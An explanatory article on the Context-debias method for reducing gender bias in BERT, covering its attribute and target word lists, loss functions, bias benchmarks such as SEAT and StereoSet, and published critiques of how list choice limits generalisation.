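# Word lists in Context-debias and similar debiasing methods, and how far they limit generalisation

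## What are gender directions and word lists, and why do debiasing methods use them?

In natural language processing, debiasing means changing a language model or its representations of words so that they carry fewer social stereotypes. Gender is the most studied case. Models learn from human-written text to associate "nurse" with "she" and "engineer" with "he". Most methods that try to undo this start from word lists, which are predefined sets of words that either define gender or ought to be free of it. *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) introduced Context-debias, a fine-tuning method that uses both kinds of list.

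### Words as vectors

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a word. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute embeddings from which words appear near each other in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions. These embeddings are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "stick", which has the same vector in "a stick" and "let's stick to". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its successors compute contextual embeddings, which depend on the surrounding sentence. The vector for "nurse" may therefore be strongly associated with "she" in one sentence and weakly in the next.

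The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles).

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose "she" is (0.8, 0.6), "he" is (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The cosine of "nurse" is 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he", which reflects a gender stereotype. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (1.6, 0), so the gender direction in this example is the horizontal axis. "Nurse" has a coordinate of 0.6 on that axis. Setting this coordinate to zero gives (0, 0.8), which is orthogonal to the gender direction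 and equally close to both pronouns, with a cosine of 0.6.

It is not orthogonal to the vectors for the pronouns themselves. Context-debias pushes a word such as "nurse" towards orthogonality with the vectors for "she" and "he" separately, which is a stricter condition than orthogonality to their difference. Any vector orthogonal to both is orthogonal to their difference, but the reverse does not hold. In this two-dimensional example, only a vector of zeros could meet the stricter condition, whereas in the 768 dimensions of the smaller BERT model many other vectors can.

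### Computing a gender direction

The idea of a gender direction comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), a study of a static word2vec embedding trained on Google News text. Researchers already knew that subtracting "woman" from "man" in such an embedding gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king". The paper showed that the same arithmetic also pairs "man" with "computer programmer" and "woman" with "homemaker".

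A direction can be defined from a single pair by subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and scaling the result to length 1. Projecting a profession's vector onto this direction shows whether the profession leans towards "she" or "he". But single pairs are noisy, because a word like "man" is also an exclamation, a verb and an old word for people in general. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences of ten pairs, including she/he, woman/man, daughter/son and Mary/John, and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, and they took it to represent gender.

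They also checked the pairs against human judgement. Crowd workers supplied words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words with a stereotyped gender, such as "sewing". The researchers then predicted each word's gender from which member of a pair it lay closer to. Accuracy was 92% for the definitional words and 89% for the stereotyped ones with she/he, and 75% and 87% with Mary/John, so the choice of pair makes some difference. But the method detects the gender of words like "sewing" about as well as that of words like "waitress". A direction can show how gendered a word's vector is, but not whether the word should be gendered, so people have to make that judgement and supply it as a second list.

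### Deciding which words to neutralise

Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gender-specific words and treated the rest as neutral, which was easier than listing the neutral ones. From a vocabulary of 26,377 words, they selected those whose dictionary definitions contained words such as "female" or "brother", reviewed them by hand, and kept 218. When in doubt, they classed a word as neutral. They did this with clothing, for instance, since people of any gender may wear a vest. They called the choice of words "subjective" and thought that it should ideally suit the application.

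To cover the full embedding of 3 million words, they trained a linear classifier on the hand-made list and used it to label the rest, which brought the gender-specific set to 6,449 words. They treated all other words as neutral. The classifier's balanced accuracy was about 95%, but its F-score, which falls when a classifier misses true cases or flags false ones, was only about 0.63.

Their main algorithm, hard debiasing, then takes two steps. First, it neutralises every neutral word by subtracting the word's component along the gender direction, as in the toy example. Second, it equalises pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" by making them differ only along the gender direction, so that a neutral word such as "babysit" is equally far from both.

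The test used automatically generated analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y". A majority of ten crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing, and 6% afterwards. That is a real improvement, but part of it follows from how the test works. The generator looks for pairs of words whose difference points along she minus he, and two neutralised words can no longer differ in that direction. Any analogy that survives must therefore contain a word that was exempt from neutralising. All nine analogies that the majority still found stereotyped do. For example, hostess/bartender, diva/superstar and maid/housekeeper contain "hostess", "diva" and "maid", which were among the 218 words that the researchers had set aside as gendered by definition. Kaneko and Bollegala similarly object that a stereotyped word escapes debiasing if the classifier wrongly takes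 it for a gender-specific one. The surviving analogies suggest that a list made by hand can have the same effect.

A shorter workshop paper by the same group, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), instead listed the words to be corrected. The group collected 438 stereotyped words from crowd workers, used 350 of them to fit a linear transformation of the whole embedding space, and held out the other 88. The variance of the held-out words along the he–she direction fell from 0.02 to 0.001, while that of randomly chosen background words hardly changed. Debiasing did therefore reach words outside the list, but under favourable conditions. The held-out words came from the same crowd answering the same question, the measurement used the same direction as the fitting, and a single linear transformation of a static embedding necessarily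 acts on every word at once. Fine-tuning a contextual model is not guaranteed to affect every word in this way.

### Attribute words and target words

The two kinds of list contain attribute words and target words. Attribute words define the groups, with "she", "woman" and "her" on one side and "he", "man" and "him" on the other. Target words should be neutral but carry a stereotype, such as "nurse", "doctor" or "professor". Kaneko and Bollegala use the terms this way, and *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) follows their usage.

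Other papers use "target" and "attribute" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) treats "she" as a target and "programmer" as an attribute. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) treats men's and women's names as targets in its career test, but gendered words as attributes in its mathematics test. From here on, "attribute words" always means the words that define gender, whatever the original paper called them.

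### Three places to intervene

Contextual models are harder to debias because they don't have a single vector per word to correct. The large version of BERT has 340 million parameters, and there is no obvious way to tell which of them encode a stereotype. Researchers have tried intervening at three points, and *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) uses one well-known method to represent each.

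Pre-processing methods change the training text. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) copies each sentence with the attribute words swapped, such as "he" for "she", and trains the model on both versions. This takes a lot of compute because it requires repeating or at least continuing pre-training.

In-processing methods change a model's weights by adding a training objective. Context-debias is one such method. It fine-tunes an existing model until the embeddings of target words are close to orthogonal to those of attribute words, and penalises moving too far from the original embeddings.

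Post-processing methods correct a model's output vectors without changing its weights. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces SentenceDebias, which extends Bolukbasi's approach from words to sentences. It collects natural sentences that contain attribute words, makes a gender-swapped copy of each, runs both versions through the model and computes a gender direction (or a subspace of several directions) from the results. It then subtracts the component along that direction or subspace from every sentence representation. Liang and colleagues left out the equalising step because nobody could list all the sentence pairs that would need it. Iterative null-space projection (INLP; Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), another post-processing method, removes a gender direction, looks for any remaining gender information, removes that too, and repeats.

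| Method | Family | What it changes | Attribute list | Target list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | Pre-processing | Training text | Yes, as pairs to swap | No |
| Context-debias | In-processing | Model weights | Yes, to represent gender | Yes, as the words to correct |
| SentenceDebias | Post-processing | Output vectors | Yes, as pairs that yield the gender direction | No |

Tokpo and colleagues warn that Context-debias and other in-processing methods need predefined attribute and target terms and may not work for words outside them. The warning is fair, but the table shows that the other two families also depend on lists. CDA leaves a sentence unchanged if its only gendered word is missing from the swap list, and SentenceDebias can remove only the kind of gender information that its pairs capture. Older methods for static embeddings also used lists. For example, GN-GloVe, which trains gender-neutral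 embeddings from scratch, relies on predefined lists of feminine, masculine and neutral words, according to *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019). Unlike CDA and SentenceDebias, Context-debias needs a second list, of target words. Its training objective acts directly on only those words, so a profession that isn't listed can benefit only indirectly, if at all.

### How researchers measure the bias

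Intrinsic bias is bias inside the pre-trained model. The oldest of the intrinsic measures still in wide use is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) of Caliskan and colleagues. It takes two sets of target words X and Y, say science words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words A and B, say male and female. For each target word w it computes

s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

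and then the effect size

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

An effect size of 0 means no difference in association, and the maximum is 2. On GloVe embeddings, Caliskan and colleagues obtained 1.24 for science versus arts and 1.06 for mathematics versus arts.

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which applies the same formula to contextual models by placing each word in a bland sentence such as "This is a nurse". Debiasing papers often report three of its tests: SEAT-6 (career and family), SEAT-7 (mathematics and arts) and SEAT-8 (science and arts). May and colleagues caution that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that it is absent.

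The log probability bias score of Kurita and colleagues uses the model's predictions instead of its vectors. For "programmer", it takes the probability that BERT fills the blank in "___ is a programmer" with "he", divides it by the probability of "he" when the profession is also blank, and takes the logarithm. The score is the result for "he" minus the result for "she". The division corrects for "he" often being more likely than "she" even when the profession is blank.

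Two further benchmarks consist of sentences written by crowd workers. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) has 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences, 262 of them about gender. In one pair, the first sentence describes a discovery that nobody would expect from a female astrophysicist, and the second says the same of a male astrophysicist. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 is ideal. BERT scored 58.0 on the gender pairs. The stereotypes are American, and the sentences are too short and isolated to capture bias that depends on a longer passage, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out.

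StereoSet (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) adds a meaningless option. For example, the blank in "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" can be filled with "soft" (stereotype), "determined" (anti-stereotype) or "fish" (meaningless). The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype, again ideally 50. The language modelling score (lms) is the percentage in which it ranks a meaningful option above the meaningless one, ideally 100. A combined score, icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50, penalises a model that becomes neutral by getting worse at modelling language. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) still treats StereoSet as foundational for work on large language models.

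The bias measures WEAT, SEAT and the log probability score also need word lists, so a list can affect both the debiasing and the measurement of bias. Delobelle and colleagues found that the measures often disagree.

### What is at stake in practice

Extrinsic bias appears in the decisions of a system built on the model, where it can harm people. In one standard test, Bias-in-Bios, a classifier predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. The usual measure is the gap in true positive rates, such as how much more often the system correctly identifies male surgeons than female surgeons. A recruiting tool with such a gap would pass over qualified women. Tokpo and colleagues pair this test with Jigsaw, a collection of online comments for training toxicity filters. A biased filter may treat harmless comments differently depending on whom they mention.

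Kurita and colleagues took 1,000 high-paying job titles from the payroll of a Maryland county and found that BERT associated 88.5% of them more strongly with "he" than with "she", which made them worry about résumé filters. But BERT also associated 78.9% of a list of negative character traits more strongly with "he", so much of the 88.5% probably reflects a general tilt towards "he" and has little to do with salaries. They found more modest but more direct evidence of bias in a system that used BERT to decide which of two named people a pronoun referred to. Its average predicted probability of "neither" was 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones, even though the training data contained slightly more male pronouns with no referent.

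## How does Context-debias work, and where does it need a list?

Kaneko and Bollegala designed Context-debias for people who use a language model that someone else has trained. Pre-training a large model takes a cluster of specialised processors, so most users download a published model and fine-tune it, meaning they train it a little further on a modest amount of text. Context-debias works by fine-tuning, so it fits this routine better than CDA, which needs further pre-training.

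Projection, the approach of Bolukbasi and colleagues, takes little compute, but it corrects one fixed vector per word. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, and each computes a new vector for every word from the previous layer's vectors for the whole sentence, so "nurse" has 12 vectors in each sentence. Dev and colleagues (2020) had used projection on BERT, but only on the vectors that enter the first layer, which don't yet reflect context. Later layers can still introduce a stereotype from the surrounding words. Fine-tuning changes the weights that compute the vectors, so it can act on every layer. On a test of logical inference between sentences, Context-debias did better than Dev and colleagues' projection on two of three bias measures.

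### Where the lists enter

Someone first has to choose an attribute list and a target list. Context-debias then takes five steps, four of which use at least one of the lists.

| Step | Role of the attribute list | Role of the target list |
|---|---|---|
| Extract sentences | Selects the sentences to preserve | Selects the sentences to debias |
| Average embeddings | Supplies the words to average | None |
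| Penalise overlap | Supplies the vectors to avoid | Supplies the words to move |
| Penalise other changes | Selects the sentences to hold in place | None |
| Weight the two penalties | None | None |

Even the last step relies on hand-picked words, because Kaneko and Bollegala tuned the weights on SEAT-6, which has its own word lists.

### From lists to sentences

Both lists are older than Context-debias. The attribute words come from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which introduced GN-GloVe. The target words come from *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, which reports 223 feminine words, 223 masculine words and 166 stereotyped professions.

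Tokpo and colleagues printed a shortened version of the Context-debias lists, and its target words include "pink" and "softball", so the 2021 target list may not be the same 166 professions. The attribute counts include repeats, and even the shortened feminine list contains "lady" four times. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* combined the GN-GloVe lists with some extra gendered words and got 388 words, fewer than the 446 entries in the GN-GloVe lists alone. If the difference comes from removing repeats, Context-debias has at most 388 different attribute words.

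Vₐ is the attribute list, Vₜ is the target list, and Ω(w) is the set of extracted sentences that contain the listed word w. A is the set of all extracted sentences with an attribute word, and T is the set of all extracted sentences with a target word. Kaneko and Bollegala took the sentences from News-commentary-v15, a text collection distributed by the organisers of a machine-translation competition. They found 11,023 sentences with a feminine word, 42,489 with a masculine word and 34,148 with a target word. They left out sentences of more than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and set aside 1,000 sentences of each type as development data.

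To avoid ambiguity, they also excluded sentences with more than one attribute word or more than one target word. This removes many ordinary sentences, including any with both "she" and "her". But as worded, the rule keeps sentences with one word of each kind, such as "The nurse said she was tired". That sentence would belong to both A and T, so one part of the training objective would push "nurse" away from its old vector while another part held it there.

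Training also leaves out any listed word that never occurs in News-commentary. The corpus has only about a quarter as many sentences for feminine words as for masculine ones, so the feminine averages in the next step are based on less text.

*ADEPT* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such gaps matter for its debiasing method, which also averages attribute words from News-commentary. One run dropped attribute words with fewer than 30 sentences, and another used the same number of sentences for both words in each pair. StereoSet's combined score improved by at most 0.3 points, and the CrowS-Pairs score moved about one point further from the ideal. The imbalance therefore seems to matter little, at least in ADEPT.

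### Averaging the attribute words

The next step turns each attribute word into a static embedding, with one vector per layer:

vᵢ(a) = (1 / |Ω(a)|) · Σₓ Eᵢ(a, x; θₑ)

Here a is an attribute word such as "she", i is the layer number, x runs over the sentences in Ω(a), and |Ω(a)| is the number of those sentences. E is the model and θₑ are its weights during debiasing, so Eᵢ(a, x; θₑ) is the contextual embedding of a in sentence x at layer i. If the model splits a word into pieces, the method averages their vectors. Kaneko and Bollegala chose averaging because Bommasani and colleagues (2020) had found that it was the best way to derive static embeddings from contextual ones.

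### Penalising the target words

The debiasing loss measures how far the target words are from orthogonality with these averages:

Lᵢ = Σₜ Σₓ Σₐ ( vᵢ(a) · Eᵢ(t, x; θₑ) )²

In this formula, t runs over the target list Vₜ, x over the sentences in Ω(t), and a over the attribute list Vₐ. The dot is the inner product, which is the numerator of cosine similarity, and squaring it makes positive and negative overlaps count equally. For a single sentence containing "nurse", the loss uses the inner products of the vector for "nurse" with the average vectors for "she", "he", "woman", "man" and every other word on the attribute list. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring these products closer to zero.

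### Holding other embeddings in place

A model could reach a loss of zero by turning every embedding into a vector of zeros, which would make it useless. Context-debias therefore adds a regulariser, which is a penalty on change:

L_reg = Σₓ Σ_w Σᵢ ‖ Eᵢ(w, x; θₑ) − Eᵢ(w, x; θ_pre) ‖²

This time x runs over A, the sentences with an attribute word, while w runs over every word in the sentence and i over all N layers of the model. θ_pre is the pre-trained weights, and the double bars give the length of a vector, so each term is the squared distance between a word's new embedding and its old one. The regulariser preserves the model's information about "she" and "he" and keeps those words close to the averages that represent them in Lᵢ.

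The full training objective adds the two parts:

L = α Lᵢ + β L_reg

The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1, and Kaneko and Bollegala require them to sum to 1. They tried values in steps of 0.1 and chose α = 0.2 and β = 0.8. The two losses are sums over different numbers of terms, so a weight of 0.2 doesn't mean that debiasing has a fifth of the influence. Each extra attribute word adds one term to Lᵢ for every target sentence, but its effect on L_reg depends on how many sentences contain it. A longer list can therefore shift the balance between debiasing and preservation even if α stays the same.

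### Orthogonal to every attribute word

To see how much Lᵢ demands beyond orthogonality to the gender direction, write the vector for "she" as c + g and the vector for "he" as c − g. Then c is the midpoint of the two, which represents what they have in common, and g is half their difference, which lies along the gender direction. For the embedding e of a target word, the two terms of the loss add up to

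(she · e)² + (he · e)² = 2(c · e)² + 2(g · e)²

The part with g measures how far the target word leans towards one gender, and hard debiasing removes only this part. The part with c penalises whatever "nurse" shares with both pronouns, such as referring to a person. In the two-dimensional example with "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8), each part is 0.46. Setting the gender coordinate to zero removes only the part with g, so half of the penalty remains and Context-debias would continue to reduce it.

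GN-GloVe and *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, which supplied the word lists for Context-debias, are narrower methods. Both penalise overlap with a single gender direction, which they compute by averaging the differences between paired masculine and feminine words. Making a vector orthogonal to that direction removes only one dimension of the embedding space, however many pairs are averaged.

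A longer list of attribute words can restrict the vectors that Context-debias adjusts more severely. If k attribute vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, a vector orthogonal to all k can vary in only 768 − k dimensions in the smaller BERT. If the vectors for all 388 words were independent, 380 dimensions would remain, about half of the space. With 768 independent vectors, only a vector of zeros would be orthogonal to all of them.

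That is the worst case. The vectors for "mother" and "grandmother" probably overlap a great deal, so adding one to a list that already has the other should add little constraint. The objective also balances Lᵢ against L_reg and doesn't enforce exact orthogonality. But a longer list isn't necessarily better, because an unusual entry brings in other meanings. The masculine list includes "monastery", so training also pushes "engineer" towards orthogonality with whatever the model has learned about monasteries. In the version that Tokpo and colleagues printed, "maid" is both an attribute word and a target word, so the loss pushes its embeddings towards orthogonality with their own average.

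Yang and colleagues object to this part of the method, which they call DPCE. They argue that it damages the model by removing the meaning of the attribute words from neutral words altogether. In their plots of BERT-large, Context-debias splits neutral words and gendered words into separate groups, so far apart that the distance between the members of a gendered pair becomes negligible by comparison. The plots are only suggestive, since the technique behind them, t-SNE, reduces many dimensions to two and does not reliably preserve large distances. But one would expect this separation from a loss that penalises the shared component c.

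ADEPT has a weaker requirement. For both the feminine and the masculine attribute, it computes how near each neutral word lies to the attribute, relative to the other neutral words, and trains the model until the two patterns match. "Nurse" can then stay close to words for people, as long as it is no closer to women than to men.

The same objection may apply to Kaneko and Bollegala's own measurements. They computed the similarity of each target word to the feminine and masculine averages, on a scale where 0 means no gender information and 1 means as much as a gendered word has. BERT's target words started close to 1 and moved towards 0 after debiasing. They concluded that the words had been highly gender-specific, but a word that scores near 1 for both genders may just have a lot in common with words for people.

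### Text that neither loss covers

The regulariser covers only sentences with an attribute word, and the debiasing loss covers only target words. A sentence with neither, such as "The committee rejected the budget", contributes to neither loss, so training does not directly debias it or penalise changes to its embeddings. Its embeddings still change, because the model computes them with the same weights that training adjusts. The same is true of the words around "nurse" in a target sentence, unless that sentence also contains an attribute word.

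Yang and colleagues' StereoSet results with BERT-large are consistent with this. For gender, they selected 149 examples about words such as "groom" and "stepmother", which are on the attribute list. On these, Context-debias lowered the language modelling score only from 86.3 to 84.4. Over all 5,770 examples, which also cover race, religion and other topics, the score fell from 84.2 to 58.0, where random guessing would give about 50. The stereotype score over all examples improved from 58.2 to 51.5, but this is hardly a success, because a model that can barely distinguish a sensible word from a meaningless one will also score near 50 on stereotypes.

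The collapse may be due to the lack of a penalty on change in other text, but there are other plausible causes. Yang and colleagues kept BERT's original layer for predicting missing words, which may no longer suit the altered embeddings. They also used the settings that Kaneko and Bollegala had tuned for smaller models.

Fine-tuning itself does not seem to be the cause. In another run, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with the ADEPT objective, and the overall language modelling score stayed at 84.4. ADEPT's regulariser covers sentences with neutral words as well as those with attribute words, but its bias penalty is also gentler, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference protected the model.

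### Six variants and their results on BERT

Kaneko and Bollegala tested six variants of Context-debias, which differ in the layers and words that the debiasing loss covers. The loss can apply to the first layer, the last layer or all layers. It can also apply to target words only, which they call token-level debiasing, or to every word w in a target sentence, which they call sentence-level debiasing:

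Lᵢ = Σₜ Σₓ Σ_w Σₐ ( vᵢ(a) · Eᵢ(w, x; θₑ) )²

Only sentence-level debiasing applies the bias penalty directly to words that are not on a list. It needs the target list just as much as the other forms do, because it applies the penalty only in sentences that contain a target word. It also pushes words that carry no stereotype, such as "the" and "said", away from the attribute words.

The table gives SEAT effect sizes for the smaller BERT. An effect size of 0 is ideal, and an asterisk marks a bias that is statistically significant at the 0.01 level. The last column is the average score on five language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, which shows how much of its usefulness the model kept.

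| Model | SEAT-6 | SEAT-7 | SEAT-8 | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 1.04* | 0.18 | 0.81* | 75.8 |
| All layers, token | 0.68* | −0.09 | 0.60* | 74.9 |
| All layers, sentence | 1.13* | 0.34 | 0.12 | 69.9 |
| Last layer, token | 1.02* | −1.18 | 0.47* | 75.2 |
| Last layer, sentence | 1.51* | −0.60 | 1.52* | 75.6 |
| First layer, token | 0.88* | 0.33 | 0.86* | 75.0 |
| First layer, sentence | 0.94* | 0.32 | 0.97* | 74.3 |

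Token-level debiasing of all layers is the only variant that brings all three scores closer to zero. Kaneko and Bollegala recommend it, partly because of their results with four other models. On BERT the improvement is moderate. The SEAT-6 score falls by about a third and the SEAT-8 score by about a quarter, but both remain significant. The SEAT-7 score was not significant before debiasing. A control run with words picked at random from the two lists also reduced BERT's bias to some extent.

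Kaneko and Bollegala attribute the advantage of token-level debiasing to its loss, which acts on the target word alone, whereas the sentence-level loss adds up contributions from every word. They argue for debiasing all layers on the grounds that models learn biases at each layer, and they support this by averaging the SEAT scores over BERT's layers instead of using only the last. The three token-level variants have similar averages. For SEAT-8 the averages are 0.46 with all layers debiased, 0.47 with the last and 0.49 with the first, and for SEAT-7 debiasing only the last layer gives the lowest average. The BERT results alone therefore give only weak support for debiasing every layer.

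The largest improvement is on SEAT-6, and it is the least trustworthy because Kaneko and Bollegala used development data from that test to choose their settings. SEAT-6 could otherwise have been the most informative test for off-list words, because it represents gender with first names, and the attribute words that Tokpo and colleagues printed include no names. SEAT-7 and SEAT-8 use words such as "mother", "uncle" and "she", nearly all of which are on the attribute list. A lower SEAT-6 score would be evidence that debiasing with words like "she" and "he" carries over to names, but choosing settings for a low score on the same test weakens that evidence.

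Two later experiments applied Context-debias to BERT-large and got opposite results. Tokpo and colleagues took their test words from Kaneko and Bollegala's lists and compared embeddings of single words instead of whole sentences. The SEAT effect size fell from 1.68 to 0.26. Yang and colleagues used the standard SEAT tests, and all three scores moved further from zero: SEAT-6 from 0.37 to 0.94, SEAT-7 from 0.42 to −0.81, and SEAT-8 from −0.26 to −0.94. Negative scores mean that the associations ran against the usual stereotype. The experiments differ in more than their test words, so the lists may not explain the whole gap. Still, of the two, only the experiment that tested words from Context-debias's training lists found an improvement.

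## Who chose the words, and does another list change the measured bias?

Kaneko and Bollegala took both of their word lists from researchers who had compiled them for other uses. Zhao and colleagues, who supplied the attribute words, sorted words into masculine, feminine and neutral by their definitions in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. Bolukbasi and colleagues had also started from WordNet, but they checked the results by hand because definitions alone are unreliable. The definition of "mating", for instance, mentions "a male and female", but the word isn't gendered. Bolukbasi's team treated doubtful words as neutral because they wanted to improve web search.

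*Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* reused the gendered words from GN-GloVe and took its stereotyped professions from a list by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Its only new list contained 1,031 neutral words, which two annotators picked from the 3,000 most frequent words in English. Context-debias doesn't use that list, so both of the lists it does use come from work on static embeddings.

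A word can work well in GN-GloVe but poorly as an attribute word in Context-debias, because GN-GloVe uses words in pairs and Context-debias uses each one on its own. When GN-GloVe takes the difference between "monastery" and "convent", most of what the two words share cancels out, and much of what remains is gender. Context-debias takes no such difference, so the shared meaning stays.

### Odd entries and what they do in training

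Tokpo and colleagues printed only those Context-debias words that the model does not split into pieces. Their list has 51 different target words, 21 feminine and 30 masculine, which include "flower", "gossip", "strong" and "terrorist" as well as jobs. "Doctor" and "professor" are missing, although Kaneko and Bollegala give both as examples of target words. Either the full list lacks them or Tokpo and colleagues dropped them when they shortened it.

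"Tailor" and "governor" count as masculine attribute words, probably because an earlier list paired them with "seamstress" and "governess". Anyone can hold these jobs, so one would expect them among the target words. Because they are attribute words, the regulariser instead keeps the embeddings in their sentences close to the originals, preserving whatever male stereotype the model already attaches to a governor. The debiasing loss pushes "carpenter" away from "tailor" and "diplomat" away from "governor", although the words in each pair are related mostly through craft work or public office. "Governor" may also have more influence than most entries, because the regulariser sums over sentences and the word is probably common in news commentary.

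"Maid" is on both lists, even though the 2019 paper defined its categories of words as mutually exclusive. Suppose "maid" occurs in n sentences with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, and let v be their average. The debiasing loss then includes the terms

(v · e₁)² + (v · e₂)² + … + (v · eₙ)² ≥ n ‖v‖⁴

The inequality holds because the average of the inner products is v · v = ‖v‖², and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. These terms can reach zero only if v is zero. But the same n sentences also contain the attribute word "maid", so the regulariser holds each embedding near its original value. The two parts of the objective therefore conflict on this word, whatever their weights. With hundreds of other attribute words in the sum, the effect on the rest of the model is probably small. The entry also does some damage to "housekeeper", a target word that training pushes away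 from its near-synonym "maid".

The masculine list also has "gay" and the feminine list has "lesbian", so the loss penalises any overlap between professions and words for sexual orientation. That might be desirable, but it's a different kind of bias from gender bias. "Deer" and "lion" are on the masculine list, although people use both words for animals of either sex. Repeated entries can also affect the loss. If the program reads the list as printed, "lady" adds four terms for each target sentence and "she" adds one.

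The scheme is also binary, since every attribute word is either feminine or masculine. The printed lists have no "they" and no word for non-binary people, so training does not directly address stereotypes about them. The debiasing loss sums over all attribute words without dividing them into two groups, so a third group could be included just by adding words to the list. A gender direction is harder to extend to a third group because a line has only two ends.

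### How researchers pick their words

Researchers in this field often borrow word lists. For *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, most often from Bolukbasi and colleagues or Caliskan and colleagues. Seven extracted words from the text under study, six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences, and five picked words by hand. A few used dictionaries, crowd workers or government statistics such as census data. The counts add up to more than 18 because some papers combined sources.

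Reusing a list helps because people have tried its words on many datasets, but a word can be rare or have another meaning in a new text. Antoniak and Mimno also could not find the full list for one paper, and for several papers they could not tell which list went with which experiment. GN-GloVe is easier to check because Zhao, Zhou and colleagues published the words in their code repository, *gn_glove*.

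Some lists already contain the association that researchers want to measure. One list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so any test of whether domestic work is associated with women is partly circular. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", and a list of unpleasant words includes "cancer", which may be more common in texts about some groups than others. Antoniak and Mimno also warn about lists that reduce a group to a few names or a gender to one of two extremes. They found that results can also depend on the frequency and part of speech of the words, the number of words, how they are paired and how similar the two lists are.

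To see how much this matters, they trained static word2vec embeddings on New York Times articles, Wikipedia articles and two sets of Goodreads book reviews. They trained each model 20 times on resampled text to separate real differences from chance. In one test, they imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history and biography. They took six published lists of female words and measured how close each list was to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for romance but very different ones for history and biography. The gap between the two genres ranged from very small to large depending on the list, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which list they used.

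Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well two opposing word lists separate along the direction they define. They ranked the whole vocabulary along that direction and used the distance between the two lists' average ranks, scaled from 0 to 1, as a coherence score. In the Wikipedia embeddings, a pair of lists made up of relatives ("sister", "mother", "aunt" and their male counterparts) scored 0.91. A pair that starts with "countrywoman", "sororal", "witches" and "countryman", "fraternal", "wizards" scored 0.38. These are probably the GN-GloVe lists, because the shortened lists in Tokpo and colleagues start with "witches" and "wizards". If so, the attribute words in Context-debias separate the genders much less cleanly than a list of relatives does, at least in static embeddings. The low score suggests that many of the entries carry little information about gender, but it doesn't directly measure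 how well Context-debias works, because the method doesn't compute a direction.

### Shuffled pairs and similar lists

Antoniak and Mimno also tested how much the pairing of the words mattered. They repeated the principal component analysis of Bolukbasi and colleagues on the New York Times embeddings, using the same ten pairs. One component dominated, with "herself", "ms" and "her" at one end and "his" and "himself" at the other. "Baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", the surname of a New York pitcher, were also at the "his" end, because the articles came from the spring of 2016. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, no component dominated, and "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" ended up at the same end.

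This is probably because "she" and "he" differ mostly in gender, whereas "she" and "son" also differ in that one is a pronoun and the other is a word for a relative. But the intended pairs don't always do better. For words about social class, shuffled pairs produced a component that explained more of the variance than pairs such as "richest" and "poorest" did. For lists of names, shuffling made no significant difference.

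The way words are paired affects CDA and SentenceDebias, but not GN-GloVe or Context-debias. GN-GloVe uses an average difference, which equals the mean of the feminine vectors minus the mean of the masculine ones however the words are paired, and Context-debias doesn't use pairs.

The similarity of the two lists also matters. Antoniak and Mimno measured it as the cosine between the lists' average vectors and compared it with the share of variance that the first principal component explained. The correlation was −0.67, so more similar lists tended to give a less clear-cut direction. This is expected, since the differences between nearly identical lists are largely noise. In an extreme case, one study's lists of Black and White surnames both contained "harris" and "robinson", and their coherence was 0.05. But the −0.67 correlation comes from artificial lists, each made up of a random noun from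 Wikipedia and its four nearest neighbours. It supports a general warning about similar lists, but we can infer little from it about the size of the effect for gender.

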